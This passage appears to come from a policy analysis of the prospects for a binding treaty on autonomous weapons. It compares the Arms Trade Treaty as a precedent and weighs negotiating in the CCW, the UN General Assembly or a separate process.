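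The Arms Trade Treaty has had a limited effect on states' conduct. The United States and Russia, both outside it, supplied about half of the major weapons traded internationally between 2020 and 2024. Some members, including Britain and France, kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen. The treaty has mattered most where courts can enforce it. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on it when it ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court later replaced that order and told the government to reassess the export licence instead. Unlike a political declaration, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could give courts in member states a similar role.

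The Arms Trade Treaty is only a partial precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The three states that blocked its text in 2013 were fairly isolated, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, supported it. Today the United States and Russia are both among the objectors. The 2013 conference had also finished drafting its treaty, while the Geneva group on autonomous weapons has only agreed on elements of one.

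### Choosing a forum before 2028

The Geneva group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Russia insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions". In his view, a separate process for autonomous weapons will depend on what the group achieves by 2028 and on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act.

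| Forum | Who decides | What could stop a treaty | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties, by consensus | One objection | The main military powers take part |
| General Assembly | 193 members, by vote | Too few votes | UN authority and almost every state |
| Separate process | Those who attend, under their own rules | Too few participants | Control over the aim, text and timetable |

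Staying in the CCW retains the lawyers and military experts who have worked on the subject for a decade. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, credits the convention with developing the idea of banning some AWS and regulating the rest, but says that it has not produced agreement on how to negotiate. Some scholars have suggested challenging the consensus rule, which they regard as a tradition rather than a legal requirement. Events at the 2026 conference suggest that this would be difficult. According to Rauf, Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates met informally all week without formally adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

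A move to the General Assembly would bring in countries that are not CCW parties, many of which took part in the regional conferences on AWS in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone in 2023 and 2024. It would also allow states to cover policing and border control, where human rights law matters more than IHL. However, SIPRI found no clear long-term plan for the subject in New York, partly because states did not want to prejudge the outcome in Geneva. The United States and some of its allies have complained that even informal talks in New York could undermine the CCW, to which Minor replies that the veto undermines it.

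She also argues that a separate treaty would give the Geneva talks more context, and points to landmines. That is a fair example, since the CCW's mine rules still bind China, India, Russia and the United States, which never joined the ban. With cluster munitions, however, once the stricter treaty existed, its members refused to accept a weaker CCW protocol, and the big producers ended up with no new rules. An AWS treaty could have either effect, depending largely on whether its members would accept weaker rules for non-members.

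Minor notes that in a separate process, any state could invite the others and choose the starting text. In 2020, when only 30 CCW parties supported a ban, some scholars thought it was too early for such a process because too few states were willing and no government had taken the lead, as Canada did on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate, more than the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink associated with a norm cascade. Austria has since led the effort in New York, but because it is outside NATO, it may find it harder than Canada or Norway did to bring American allies along. Most of SIPRI's interviewees still considered a process outside the UN unlikely or undesirable until every option inside it had failed.

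After the November decision, the ICRC urged states to "find a way to deliver" on the call by 163 governments for negotiations, Anews reported. Supporters could use both forums, working in Geneva until 2028 while asking the Assembly in late 2027 to schedule a conference for 2029. If the CCW could not agree on a binding protocol, the Geneva text would go to that conference. Setting a date would put some pressure on Russia and the United States, which could no longer assume that blocking the CCW would end the matter. But they might also use it as an excuse to stop cooperating in Geneva.

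If such a conference adopted a treaty in 2029, and ratifications came as quickly as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty, it would enter into force around the beginning of 2031. If supporters waited for the Geneva group to finish before going to the Assembly, the treaty would probably enter into force at least a year later.
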